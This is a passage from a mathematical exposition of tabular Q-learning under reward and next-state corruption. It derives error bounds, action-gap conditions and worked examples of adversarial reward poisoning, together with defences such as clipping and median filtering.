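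By the same calculation, the block after that takes the estimate back to +εC/3. With C = 100 and ε = 1%, it swings between about +1/3 and −1/3 forever.

The doubling is essential, because if the adversary changed sign every hundred rounds instead, the estimate would converge to 0, the correct value. Complete pairs of blocks would cancel, and the remainder could shift the average by at most 100εC/n. Block length matters because time in the differential equation that approximates Q-learning advances by the step size. A block that doubles the number of rounds always lasts about ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the estimate has the same time to respond in every block. A block of a hundred rounds lasts about 100/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

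Q-learning still converges to Q̃ when the bias changes over time, as long as the bias approaches a fixed table Δ and the variance stays bounded. The difference between the current bias and Δ tends to zero, and so does its weighted average.

Huang and Zhu note that whether the adversary wants convergence depends on its aim. To teach the learner a particular policy, it needs the Q-table to converge to values that make that policy look best. If it only wants to prevent convergence, alternation works better. The asynchronous model of Maity and Mitra (2026) permits both strategies. The 2024 theorem does not extend to this model because the table may not have a limit. Maity and Mitra instead bound how far a robust algorithm's estimate is from Q* after a given number of steps, which is meaningful whether or not the table converges.

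### Corruption that stops or becomes rare

Finitely many false rewards do not affect the limit. After the last one, the run is ordinary Q-learning that starts from a distorted table, and the convergence theorems hold for any starting table. The step-size conditions still hold, since removing finitely many terms can't make an infinite sum finite.

The effect may take a very long time to fade, though. If the estimate in the one-action example starts at its correct value of 10, the step sizes are 1/(t+1) from t = 1, and only the first reward is false, at −100, then the first update moves the estimate to −40.5. After a million updates, the estimate is still roughly −4, about 14 too low. The error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the tenth root of the number of updates.

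Infinitely many false rewards can also leave the limit unchanged if they become rare enough. Suppose that γ = 0, the step size is 1/n and the genuine rewards have mean 0, and let the adversary insert a false reward C in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After n rounds it has inserted about √n false rewards, which shift the average by about C/√n, which tends to zero. But equally rare false rewards can change the limit if they grow. If the false reward in round k² is Ck, the false rewards up to round n add up to about Cn/2, so the average converges to C/2 even though the share of false rewards still tends to zero.

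### One entry at a time

Asynchronous Q-learning also converges to Q̃ under the same fixed contamination, provided that the learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the step-size conditions hold over the visits to each pair. Tsitsiklis's theorem covers this case. How often the learner visits a pair affects how fast its entry converges but not the limit, because the fixed-point equations do not contain the visit frequencies.

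Maity and Mitra (2026) also assume that the path does not cycle through the states with a fixed period, but this condition isn't needed for infinitely many visits. Q-learning can also converge when the behaviour policy follows the current table, if the policy keeps exploring. Corruption then changes which pairs the learner visits most, but the limit stays the same. Without exploration the argument fails, and even a single false reward can have a permanent effect. In the example with two actions, the rewards are 1 and 0.5 and the optimal values are 10 and 9.5. Suppose the table is correct, the step size is 0.1, and the learner always takes the action with the larger entry. One false reward of −100 lowers the better action's entry from 10 to −0.1. The learner switches to the other action, whose entry gradually falls from 9.5 towards 5. Because that entry stays above −0.1, the learner never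 tries the better action again.

### False next states

An adversary that can falsify the observed next state changes another part of the operator. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, Maity and Mitra use a separate random draw to decide whether the next state is corrupted, with probability ε′. The learner still knows its current state, so it updates the right entry, but it may compute the target from the value of the wrong next state.

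Their adversary may choose the false state in light of the whole history. To obtain a fixed limit, suppose instead that it always draws the false state from the same distribution U(· | s, a). The next states that the learner observes then follow the mixed transition probabilities

P̃(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε′) P(s′ | s, a) + ε′ U(s′ | s, a)

and the operator becomes

Q ↦ R(s, a) + Δ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̃(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

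The mixed probabilities still add up to 1, so this operator is also a contraction at rate γ. By the same argument as for rewards, Q-learning converges to its unique fixed point, which now solves an MDP with different rewards and transitions. Maity and Mitra allow the two coins to be correlated, but this doesn't change the limit, because the target adds the reward and the next-state value, and the mean of a sum does not depend on correlation. In their simulations, the false state is equally likely to be any state, so U is uniform.

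False next states differ from false rewards in two ways. Their effect on the mean target is

γ ε′ Σₛ′ [ U(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a) ] maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

which depends on the current table, so no fixed Δ can represent it throughout the run. It also has a natural limit, because the adversary has to name a state that exists. The effect can't exceed γε′ times the gap between the most and the least valuable state in the table. If an action always leads to a state whose best entry is 10, and the adversary reports a state worth 0 in 1% of cases, the mean target falls by only 0.09 when γ = 0.9.

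False rewards can remove this limit. Suppose the adversary first uses them to raise the highest Q-value in another state to 10,000. Reporting that state as the next state in 1% of cases then raises the mean target by about 90, even if every reward for the action itself is genuine.

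## How far the learned values can move

The corrupted limit Q̃ and the correct table Q* are fixed points of two operators that differ only by the reward bias Δ. Subtracting one fixed-point equation from the other gives a bound in three lines:

Q̃ − Q* = T̃(Q̃) − T*(Q*) = Δ + [ T*(Q̃) − T*(Q*) ]

‖Q̃ − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖Δ‖∞ + γ ‖Q̃ − Q*‖∞

‖Q̃ − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖Δ‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The second line uses the contraction property, and the third collects the terms in ‖Q̃ − Q*‖∞. The largest error in the learned values is therefore at most the largest reward bias times the effective horizon. Huang and Zhu proved this bound for consistent false costs, and *Why Vanilla Q-Learning Breaks Under Corrupted Rewards* gives the same derivation for contaminated rewards.

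Huang and Zhu consider the bound reassuring for the learner, since a tiny change in the costs can't move the learned values very far. How tiny the change has to be depends on the discount factor, because the bound is 10 times the change when γ = 0.9 and 1,000 times the change when γ = 0.999.

The factor 1/(1−γ) cannot be made smaller in general. In a problem with one state and one action, the value is R/(1−γ) with the true rewards and (R+Δ)/(1−γ) with the corrupted ones, so the shift is Δ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.1 shifts the value by 10. The learner collects the same bias at every step, and the first 69 steps account for half of the shift. Maity and Mitra (2026) use this one-state problem to prove a limit on what any learner can achieve, because an error in the mean reward is multiplied by 1/(1−γ) in the value. The bound is also exact in every MDP where the bias is the same for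 all state-action pairs, since every Q-value then shifts by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1−γ).

The same factor also scales the values. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a value of 100, so a 10% error in the reward gives a 10% error in the value, which is an error of 10. But the differences between action values may not grow with this factor. In the example where two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.5 and lead back to the same state, the optimal values differ by 0.5 whatever γ is, so an error of 10 is 20 times the difference.

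There is also a lower bound. Solving the first line for Δ and applying the contraction property gives ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ (1+γ)‖Q̃ − Q*‖∞, so at least one entry must shift by ‖Δ‖∞/(1+γ) or more. That is over half of the largest bias. Two states that lead to each other, with one action each and biases of +0.1 and −0.1, attain this minimum. With γ = 0.99, the first state's value shifts by

0.1 − 0.099 + 0.09801 − … = 0.1/1.99 ≈ 0.05

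If the largest bias in the rewards is 0.1, the largest error in the learned values can be 10 or 0.05, depending on where the biases are and what signs they have.

### The exact shift for a fixed policy

For a fixed policy π, we can calculate the shift exactly. Let Pπ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under π. Its entry for moving from (s, a) to (s′, a′) is P(s′ | s, a) times the probability that π picks a′ in s′. The policy's action values Qπ then satisfy a linear equation with no maximum in it:

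Qπ = R + γPπQπ, so Qπ = (I − γPπ)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. Replacing R with R + Δ changes the values by

D(π) = (I − γPπ)⁻¹ Δ = Δ + γPπΔ + γ²Pπ²Δ + …

The entry of D(π) for a pair (s, a) is the expected discounted sum of the biases along a path that starts with action a in state s and follows π from then on. It is the Q-value that (s, a) would have under π if Δ were the reward.

Q-learning does not evaluate a fixed policy, and corruption may change which policy is optimal. Write π* for an optimal policy under the true mean rewards R, and π̃ for an optimal policy under the corrupted means R + Δ. At every entry of the table,

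D(π*) ≤ Q̃ − Q* ≤ D(π̃)

The lower bound comes from evaluating π* with the corrupted rewards, which gives the values Q* + D(π*). No policy can have higher values than Q̃ with those rewards, so Q̃ ≥ Q* + D(π*).

The upper bound comes from evaluating π̃ with the true rewards, which gives the values Q̃ − D(π̃). No policy has higher values than Q* under the true rewards, so Q* ≥ Q̃ − D(π̃), and therefore Q̃ − Q* ≤ D(π̃).

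The earlier bound follows from this one. Each entry of D(π) is a weighted sum of biases with nonnegative weights that add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so its absolute value is at most ‖Δ‖∞/(1−γ).

If one policy is optimal under both sets of rewards, the two sides are equal and the shift is exactly D(π*). Huang and Zhu derive this case for costs. They point out that as long as the learned policy stays the same, the formula depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so an adversary that knows the transitions can calculate the effect of a change in advance. They also note that if the adversary changes the cost of only one state-action pair, every learned value is piecewise linear in that cost.

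The two-action example shows where the pieces meet. With γ = 0.9, the limits are:

| Bias | Learned value of the first action | Learned value of the second action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9.5 |
| +0.4 on the second action | 10 | 9.9 |
| +1.5 on the second action | 19 | 20 |
| −0.4 on the first action | 6 | 5.9 |
| −1.5 on the first action | 4 | 5 |
| −100 on the first action | −94.5 | 5 |

Raising the second action's reward by up to 0.5 raises only that action's value, by the same amount. Beyond 0.5, the corrupted optimal policy takes the second action at every step, so each further unit of bias adds 10 to that action's value and 9 to the first action's. With a bias of 1.5, the second action's value rises by 10.5, which lies between the bounds of 1.5 given by π* and 15 given by π̃.

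Lowering the first action's reward produces the opposite pattern. The action's value at first falls by 10 per unit of bias. Once the bias drops below −0.5, the optimal policy under the corrupted rewards avoids the action, so the action's value includes the bias only once and falls by only 1 per unit.

The asymmetry holds in general because each entry of Q̃ is a maximum, over policies, of quantities that are linear in Δ. Raising the reward of a poor action can make the optimal policy repeat it, and the bias then accumulates. Lowering the reward of a good action has less effect when the policy can switch to another action. If the adversary lowers the rewards for every action in a state that the process can't leave, switching actions doesn't help and the whole loss accumulates.

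### Repeated visits

Suppose the reward is biased for only one state-action pair, by δ. For a fixed policy, each Q-value shifts by δ times the expected discounted number of visits to that pair. If the path starts at the pair and returns every k steps, the pair's own Q-value shifts by δ/(1−γᵏ). With γ = 0.99, the shift is 100δ if the path returns at every step, about 10.5δ if it returns every 10 steps, and about 1.6δ if it returns every 100 steps. If the path never returns, the shift is δ.

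The visits that count are those of the policy whose values we are calculating, not those of the behaviour policy that collects the data.

The evidence that the factor 1/(1−γ) can't be improved comes from the self-looping state. *Why Vanilla Q-Learning Breaks Under Corrupted Rewards* also offers a five-state example as evidence that the bound isn't loose, but in that example the process leaves the biased state at once and never returns, so the values shift by exactly the bias, whatever γ is. The example does show that the bias can be as large as the adversary likes.

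A reward bias of δ on a state-action pair that is visited only once can still affect many Q-values. If the policy stays the same and a path reaches the biased pair after k steps, the value at the start of the path shifts by γᵏδ. With γ = 0.99, a value 100 steps earlier shifts by 37% of the bias.

### Fraction and magnitude

Under Huber contamination, the bias is ε times the difference between the adversary's mean reward and the true one, so larger false rewards can make up for a smaller ε. In the self-looping state with γ = 0.99, an adversary that wants to shift the value by 10 needs a bias of 0.1 and can get it in any of these ways:

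| Share of false rewards | Distance of the false reward from the true mean | Standard deviation of observed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 10 |
| One in a million | 100,000 | 100 |

The last column assumes that the genuine and false rewards are both constant. All four attacks lead to the same limit, but the rarer ones make convergence noisier and take longer to have any effect. If one reward in a million is false, a learner that receives 10,000 rewards has about a 99% chance of receiving no false ones.

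Over an unlimited run, any positive ε is enough to move the learned values Q̃ arbitrarily far from Q*. Maity and Mitra (2024) prove that this can happen even when ε is small. The lower bound of ‖Δ‖∞/(1+γ) extends this result to every MDP, because if the bias on any state-action pair can grow without limit, so can the error in at least one Q-value.

Robust statistics measures this weakness by an estimator's breakdown point, the smallest share of the observations that an adversary must replace to move the estimate as far as it likes. The average of n numbers has a breakdown point of 1/n, because adding nD to a single observation moves the average by D, and D can be any number. This share tends to zero as the sample grows. An adversary must replace about half of the sample to move the median without limit.

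Maity and Mitra observe that learning Q* in an MDP with one state and one action amounts to estimating a mean. Ordinary Q-learning does this by averaging, so corrupting a constant fraction of the rewards, however small, can change its limit, although a single false reward does not.

Replacing the average with the median isn't a general solution. If an action pays 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise, its mean reward is 1 but its median is 0. (Trimmed means, which limit the influence of extreme observations, are a better substitute.)

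### Rewards in a known range

The picture changes if all observed rewards, genuine and false, lie between −r and r. The adversary's mean and the true mean can then differ by at most 2r, so no bias exceeds 2εr, and

‖Q̃ − Q*‖∞ ≤ 2εr/(1−γ)

The possible values run from −r/(1−γ) to r/(1−γ), a range of 2r/(1−γ), so the largest possible shift is a fraction ε of the range. With ε = 0.01, r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest shift is 2 and the range is 200. The value of the self-looping state falls by this much, from 100 to 98, if the genuine reward is always 1 and the false one always −1. A shift of 2 can still matter a great deal, because the optimal values in the two-action example differ by only 0.5.

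The bound also holds when a Huber adversary changes its distribution over time and keeps the table from converging. At every step, the mean observed reward is within 2εr of the true one, so the boxes around Q* in Tsitsiklis's proof still shrink, but only to a half-width of 2εr/(1−γ). The table may keep moving inside that final box.

A strong adversary can exceed this bound at times, because it chooses which rounds to corrupt. With γ = 0, step sizes of 10/(t+10) and ε = 1%, the last 1% of rounds in a long run carry about 9.6% of the weight in the estimate. An adversary that corrupts only those rounds can move the estimate by up to about 0.19r, nearly ten times the Huber limit of 0.02r.

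The learner can keep rewards between −r and r by clipping, which means replacing any reward above r with r and any reward below −r with −r. If the genuine rewards all lie in this range, clipping changes only false ones. In the one-action example, inserting −100 in 1% of rounds moved the limit from 10 to −0.1. If the learner clips at r = 1, each −100 becomes −1, the mean observed reward is 0.98, and the limit is 9.8.

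The shift can therefore be arbitrarily large only because the observed rewards are unbounded. In their proof, Maity and Mitra assume that genuine rewards lie in a fixed range but let false ones take any value. If the learner knew that range and clipped rewards to it, the shift would be limited. Maity and Mitra discuss a similar remedy, ignoring every reward outside the range, but object that it may fail when genuine rewards have no upper or lower limit.

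Clipping rewards can also distort the learned values when there is no adversary. Suppose the learner clips rewards at 10, and an action's genuine reward is 100 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Clipping lowers the mean reward from 1 to 0.1. If the action leads back to the same state and γ = 0.9, the learned value is 1 instead of 10.

A limit on reward size can also restrict an adversary that wants to impose a policy rather than distort values. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that act in repeated episodes and whose performance improves at the best possible rate, up to constant factors. With unbounded rewards, an adversary can make any such learner follow any chosen policy by changing rewards alone, and the total contamination it needs grows no faster than the square root of the length of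 the run. With bounded rewards, changing rewards alone can't guarantee success, but the adversary can succeed if it also changes the learner's actions. These results are about total contamination instead of a fixed fraction ε, so they don't test the bound of 2εr/(1−γ).

Knowing the range also improves what a learner can guarantee from a finite sample. In their paper on batching, Maity and Mitra consider the average of M clipped observations when genuine values lie in a known range. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a small chance of failure, its error is at most a constant times

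(width of the range) × ( ε + √( log(8/δ) / M ) )

The second term vanishes as M grows, leaving an error proportional to ε. If the learner knows only that the genuine rewards have finite variance, the corresponding bound for the trimmed mean contains √ε times the standard deviation instead of ε times the range. Reducing the corruption fraction by a factor of 100 then shrinks that part of the bound by a factor of 10, compared with 100 when the range is known.

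## Two worked examples in which the best action is reversed

An error in the learned values changes the learner's behaviour only if it changes which action has the highest value in some state. Maity and Mitra (2024) prove that a Huber adversary can cause such a change while also pushing the values arbitrarily far from the correct ones. Their proof is a five-state MDP that we can solve by hand. Its false rewards are so much larger than the genuine ones that a simple filter would catch them. In a second example, with two loops, the false rewards stay within the normal range and still reverse the best action.

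### The five-state problem

The learner starts in state 1 and chooses between two actions, left and right. In every other state both actions have the same effect, so only the choice in state 1 matters.

| State | Action | True reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | d | 2 with probability p, otherwise 5 |
| 1 | right | −d | 3 with probability p, otherwise 4 |
| 2 | either | 1 | 2 with probability p, otherwise 5 |
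| 3 | either | 1 | 3 with probability p, otherwise 4 |
| 4 and 5 | either | 0 | the same state forever |

The constant d is positive. Going left gives an immediate reward of d, and going right gives −d. After that, the two sides of the problem are mirror images, so left is the better action.

Maity and Mitra based the design on a class of problems from *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012). There, too, an action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and repeats with probability p, until the process moves to a state that gives no reward. The learner has to estimate p, and because the state repeats, a small error in p causes a much larger error in the action's value. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9966, raising p by 0.001 increases that value from about 74 to about 80. Azar and colleagues use this sensitivity to prove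 that the number of samples any learner needs to estimate Q* grows at least in proportion to 1/(1−γ)³. Maity and Mitra keep the repeating states, but their adversary falsifies only the rewards in state 1.

To find the correct values, start at the end. States 4 and 5 are worth 0. In state 2, each step earns 1 and the process stays there with probability p, so

Q*(2, a) = 1 + γp Q*(2, a), which gives Q*(2, a) = 1/(1 − γp)

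State 3 has the same value. Whichever action the learner takes in state 1, it reaches one of these two states with probability p. Everything after the first reward is therefore worth the same amount on both sides, the continuation value β = γp/(1 − γp), and

Q*(1, left) = d + β and Q*(1, right) = −d + β

With p = 0.9, γ = 0.9 and d = 1, the continuation value is 0.81/0.19 = 4.263. Going left is worth 5.263 and going right is worth 3.263.

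### The attack

With probability ε in each round, the adversary reports −C for going left and C for going right. The mean observed rewards in state 1 become (1−ε)d − εC for left and −(1−ε)d + εC for right. The continuation value stays the same because no other reward changes, so Q-learning converges to

Q̃(1, left) = (1−ε)d − εC + β

Q̃(1, right) = −(1−ε)d + εC + β

Maity and Mitra then set C = [ (2−ε)d + κ ] / ε, where κ is any positive number. This gives −d − κ + β for left and d + κ + β for right, so both entries are wrong by 2d + κ. Because the adversary can choose κ, it can make the error arbitrarily large, however small ε is.

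With ε = 1% and κ = 1, the false rewards are −299 for left and 299 for right. The learned values are 2.263 for going left and 6.263 for going right. Each is off by 3, and the learner now prefers to go right.

The attack in the proof is stronger than a reversal requires. The continuation value is the same for both actions and drops out of the comparison, so right looks better as soon as its mean observed reward is the higher of the two. This happens when

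C > (1−ε)d / ε

which is 99 in the example. At exactly 99, both actions have a mean observed reward of 0. Larger values of C add to the error but don't change the choice any further:

| C | Learned value of left | Learned value of right | Error in each value | Return lost from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.263 | 3.263 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 4.753 | 3.773 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.253 | 4.273 | 1.01 | 2 |
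| 299 | 2.263 | 6.263 | 3 | 2 |
| 10,000 | −94.747 | 103.273 | 100.01 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | −9,994.747 | 10,003.273 | 10,000.01 | 2 |

If the adversary falsifies the rewards of only one action, it must shift that action's mean by the full difference of 2 instead of shifting each action's mean by 1. The threshold for C then rises from 99 to 199, whichever action it picks. Rarer attacks also raise the threshold, to 999 when ε = 0.1% and both actions are under attack.

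### Unlimited error, limited loss

In the last two columns of the table, the error is the distance between the learned values and the correct ones, and the lost return is the genuine reward the learner gives up by acting on the learned values. From state 1, the lost return is 5.263 − 3.263 = 2. In general it is 2d, an expression that does not include κ. Once the learner has switched to the worse action, the adversary can't make it do anything worse, because there are only two actions and the learner's later actions don't matter.

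In the slides for their 2026 conference paper, Maity and Mitra write that ordinary Q-learning "fails catastrophically" under corrupted rewards. That fairly describes a value estimate of 10,003 for a state worth 5.263, but it is too strong for the learner's behaviour in this example, which loses at most 38% of the achievable return. When C = 50, the learner loses none of the return, although its value estimates are already wrong.

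The loss stops growing only because the learner has no decision to make before state 1. Suppose we add a state 0, where the learner can either collect 100 and stop or move to state 1 for no reward. The true value of moving is 0.9 × 5.263 = 4.737, so the learner should take the 100. But the attack on state 1 raises the apparent value of moving, which exceeds 100 once C is above about 10,800. The learner then moves to state 1, goes right and gets a true return of 0.9 × 3.263 = 2.937. This is about 97 less than it would have got by stopping, even though the adversary corrupts rewards only in state 1.

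In this larger problem, a reversal in state 1 lowers the true return only slightly, but a large overestimate of that state's value lowers it a great deal. The size of the value error therefore matters whenever other decisions depend on the inflated entry. Even so, the loss in true return is limited, unlike the value error, because whatever policy the learner ends up with can fall short of the best one by at most the difference between the best and worst true returns.

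### Why the discount factor plays no part

With κ = 1, the largest reward bias in the five-state problem is 3, so the general bound on the shift is 30, or 300 if γ = 0.99. The actual shift equals the bias of 3 in both cases because the process never returns to state 1.

The total loss grows if we change the problem slightly so that states 4 and 5 give a reward of 0 for one step and then lead back to state 1. The threshold for C remains 99, because both actions still have the same continuation value. But the learner now makes the same mistake every time it returns to state 1, and each mistake loses 2 units of reward. The total loss rises from 2 to about 3.5 with γ = 0.9, and to about 20 with γ = 0.99.

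An adversary could also exploit the existing repetition by attacking states 2 and 3 instead of state 1. Lowering the mean reward in state 2 by δ reduces the value of going left by βδ, and raising the mean reward in state 3 by δ increases the value of going right by the same amount. The choice reverses once βδ exceeds d. With β = 4.263, this requires a bias of 0.235, compared with 1 in state 1. At ε = 1%, false rewards of −22.5 in state 2 and 24.5 in state 3 are enough.

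If p and γ are both 0.99, β rises to about 49, and a bias of 0.021 is enough to reverse the best action. If the genuine reward is 1, the false rewards then need to be only about −1.1 and 3.1.

### How quickly the attack takes hold

The large false rewards make the observations very noisy. With C = 299, the observed reward for going left is 1 in 99% of rounds and −299 in the other 1%, so its standard deviation is about 30. If the learner averages its observations, using step sizes of 1/n, the standard deviation of the average is still about 0.9 after 1,000 rounds and 0.3 after 10,000, and it takes about 90,000 rounds to fall to 0.1.

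The order of the two actions settles much sooner. In the synchronous model, −299 for left and 299 for right always arrive together, because one coin toss covers the whole round. A genuine round favours left by 2 and a false round favours right by 598. If k of the first n rounds are false, the average difference in favour of right is

−2 + 600k/n

If the values of states 2 and 3 are already known and we ignore the small noise from the next state, the action "right" has the higher estimated value whenever more than 1 round in 300 has been false. The expected share is 1 in 100, three times as high. After 100 rounds, about 63% of runs have had at least one false round, which is enough to reverse the choice at that point. After 1,000 rounds, the wrong action has the higher estimate in about 99% of runs, although the estimates may still be off from their limits by 1 or more.

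The attack is easy to see in the reward log because the false rewards fall outside the range of −1 to 1, which contains every genuine reward. A learner that knows this range and discards everything outside it recovers the correct values exactly. If it clips the false rewards to −1 and 1 instead, its values for the two actions are 5.243 and 3.283, which are close to the correct values and in the right order.

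### Two loops with rewards between 0 and 1

Less conspicuous false rewards can also reverse the best action if the two actions are close in value and the false rewards occur at every step over a long horizon. Suppose the learner starts in a state with two actions, both with a reward of 0. One leads to a loop that gives a reward of 0.50 per step forever, and the other to a loop that gives 0.49. The discount factor is 0.99, and all rewards must lie between 0 and 1.

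A loop that yields a reward of m per step has value m/(1−γ) = 100m. The start state comes one step earlier, so the action that leads to the loop has value 99m. The correct values of the two actions are 49.5 and 48.51, so the learner should choose the 0.50 loop.

Now let the adversary replace 2% of the rewards. In the 0.50 loop it inserts zeros, and in the 0.49 loop it inserts ones. The mean observed rewards become

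0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.49

0.98 × 0.49 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.5002

and the start-state values change accordingly:

| Loop the action leads to | True mean reward | Mean observed reward | Correct value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 loop | 0.50 | 0.49 | 49.5 | 48.51 |
| 0.49 loop | 0.49 | 0.5002 | 48.51 | 49.52 |

The learner chooses the 0.49 loop. Its estimated return is 49.52, but its actual return is 48.51, which is 0.99 below the optimal return. The largest error in the table is 1.02, in the entry for the 0.49 loop. This error is the reward bias of 0.0102 amplified by the full factor of 1/(1−γ) = 100. The five-state problem does not show this full amplification.

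Compared with that problem, the value error is small and the lost return is almost as large as the error. The attack would also be hard to spot in the learned values. The best entry in the start state is 49.52 and its correct value is 49.5, so a designer who knew roughly what value to expect would see nothing wrong. The mistake would show only in the genuine rewards the learner collects afterwards.

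The adversary needs even less than 2%. For a general ε, the two mean observed rewards are 0.50(1−ε) and 0.49(1−ε) + ε. The second is larger when

ε > 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.99%

With ε = 1%, the means are 0.495 and 0.4951, and the start-state values are 49.005 and about 49.015. The learner takes the action with the larger entry, however small the difference, so it loses the same 0.99 as before. If the adversary could falsify the rewards in only one of the loops, it would need an ε of about 2%, slightly more to lower the 0.50 loop's mean enough and slightly less to raise the other's enough.

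The discount factor doesn't appear in the threshold because both loops last forever, so changing it multiplies their values by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A larger discount factor does increase the total loss from choosing the worse loop. The learner loses 0.01 per step, which adds up to 0.09 with γ = 0.9, 0.99 with γ = 0.99 and 9.99 with γ = 0.999.

As in the five-state problem, the process never returns to the start, so an asynchronous learner that follows a single path would get stuck in one loop. The calculation applies to synchronous Q-learning and to an asynchronous learner that restarts from time to time, as long as it visits every state-action pair infinitely often and never treats a restart as a transition.

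### Filters and random rewards

Discarding or clipping rewards outside the range from 0 to 1 has no effect on this attack, because zeros and ones are legitimate values. The genuine reward in each loop is constant and makes up 98% of the observations, so the median observation equals the genuine reward. Maity and Mitra (2026) point out that this holds in any problem with constant true rewards if the learner has seen enough samples of each state-action pair and ε is below one half. Replacing each observed reward with the median so far for that pair would therefore undo the attack in the five-state problem as well.

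The median loses this advantage when the genuine rewards are random. Suppose each step gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 50% in the better loop and 49% in the worse one. The mean rewards, and therefore the correct values, are the same as before. The adversary again replaces 2% of the rewards in each loop, using zeros in the better loop and ones in the worse one. The learner then sees ones 49% of the time in the better loop and 50.02% of the time in the worse one.

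Ordinary Q-learning converges to the same wrong values as in the table. Using the median does far worse in the long run, because the median reward is 0 in the better loop, where most rewards are 0, and 1 in the worse loop, where most are 1. A learner that used medians would value the two actions at 0 and 99.

A better filter can't fix this, because a false 0 looks the same as a genuine one. The observed rewards have the same distribution as in a problem without an adversary, where the loops give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 49% and 50.02%. In that problem, the action the learner prefers is the right one. So no algorithm that sees only these rewards and transitions can reliably choose the better action in both problems, however long it runs.

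## Which reward biases change the learned policy

The attacks on the five-state problem and the two loops succeed only if the false rewards are large or frequent enough to cancel the difference in value between two actions. A state's action gap is the difference in Q* between its best and second-best actions. Comparing the action gaps with the reward bias shows which decisions are safe.

### The action-gap condition

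Under stationary Huber contamination, no learned value ends up further than ‖Δ‖∞/(1−γ) from the correct one. For the two best actions in a state to swap places, the value of the better one must fall or that of the other must rise, and the two shifts together must cover the whole gap. The best action therefore stays best whenever

action gap > 2‖Δ‖∞/(1−γ)

If this holds in every state, the learned policy is optimal. If several actions tie for best, the relevant gap is between them and the best remaining action. The learner may then pick any of the tied actions without reducing its expected return.

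With γ = 0.9 the gap must exceed 20 times the largest bias, and with γ = 0.99 it must exceed 200 times the largest bias. Smaller factors would not be enough in general. If the adversary in the five-state problem lowers the mean of every reward on the left side by δ and raises the mean of every reward on the right side by δ, the value of going left falls by δ/(1−γ) and the value of going right rises by the same amount. With a gap of 2 and γ = 0.9, the guarantee covers any δ below 0.1, and the order reverses as soon as δ exceeds 0.1.

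If all rewards lie in a known range of width w, no bias exceeds εw, and the condition becomes a limit on the corruption fraction:

ε < (1−γ) × (smallest action gap) / (2w)

For the two loops this gives 0.495%, half the true threshold of 0.99%. The limit is cautious because it allows for a bias of the full εw, but when the genuine mean is near the middle of the range, the adversary can create only about half that bias.

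### How much return a wrong policy loses

When the bias is too large for the condition, the learner may adopt a policy π̃ that is optimal for the observed rewards but not for the true ones. Write V(π) for the true expected return of a policy π from some state, and Ṽ(π) for its return when the mean observed rewards replace the true ones. For every policy the two differ by at most ‖Δ‖∞/(1−γ), which we can call B. Then

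V(π̃) ≥ Ṽ(π̃) − B ≥ Ṽ(π*) − B ≥ V(π*) − 2B

The middle step holds because no policy earns a higher return than π̃ under the observed rewards. The learner therefore loses at most 2‖Δ‖∞/(1−γ) of true return, the same quantity as in the action-gap condition. The five-state problem with biases on both sides also attains this limit, since a bias just above 0.1 lowers the learner's true return by 2.

There is an older bound on the loss from acting on inaccurate values. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider any table whose entries all lie within η of Q*. They prove that a greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest entry in each state, loses at most 2η/(1−γ). For Q̃ we know that η is at most ‖Δ‖∞/(1−γ), so their result gives

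2‖Δ‖∞/(1−γ)²

Singh and Yee's bound is looser than the direct bound by a further factor of 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and a largest bias of 0.01, the direct bound is 2 and theirs is 200. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds 100, so a bound of 200 is useless. Singh and Yee also give a version for a planner that has the wrong payoffs, which leads to the same expression.

Singh and Yee's theorem covers every table near Q*, including tables that no reward function close to the true one could produce. Suppose a single state has two actions that lead back to it and differ in reward by g. If the better action's entry is too low by slightly more than g/2 and the other's is too high by the same amount, the learner picks the worse action. It then loses g at every step, or g/(1−γ) in total discounted reward, which is the limit the theorem gives. But to make Q-learning converge to such a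 table, the adversary needs a reward bias of about g(1+γ)/2, which is nearly twice the error in each entry when γ is close to 1.

In that example, a designer who knew that the actual value error was g/2 would get a tighter bound from Singh and Yee's result, which gives g/(1−γ), than from the direct bound, which is (1+γ) times as large. The direct bound is better when the designer knows only the reward bias.

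Singh and Yee acknowledge that nobody can compute η without knowing the optimal values, and they suggest estimating a bound on it from how much a Bellman update still changes the table. This estimate is misleading when rewards are corrupted. The learner can only compute it from the rewards it observes, so the estimate measures the distance to Q̃ and approaches zero as the table settles on the wrong values.

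They also warn that a policy can lose little return and still fail at the task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away, and γ = 0.9. The goal is then worth about 0.00003 at the start. If the learner can stand still and the reward for doing so is biased upward by 0.000004 per step, standing still forever appears to be worth 0.00004. The learner therefore stays where it is and never reaches the goal, although it loses only about 0.00003 in return.

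### Biases that leave the policy unchanged

A large bias can leave the learned policy unchanged. If the bias is the same constant c for every state-action pair, it shifts every policy's return by c/(1−γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same. With c = 100 and γ = 0.99, every learned value is 10,000 too high, but the learned policy is still optimal.

If the mean observed reward is kR(s, a) for some positive k, every expected return is multiplied by k, so the best policy also stays the same. A negative k would reverse the order of the policies and make the worst one look best.

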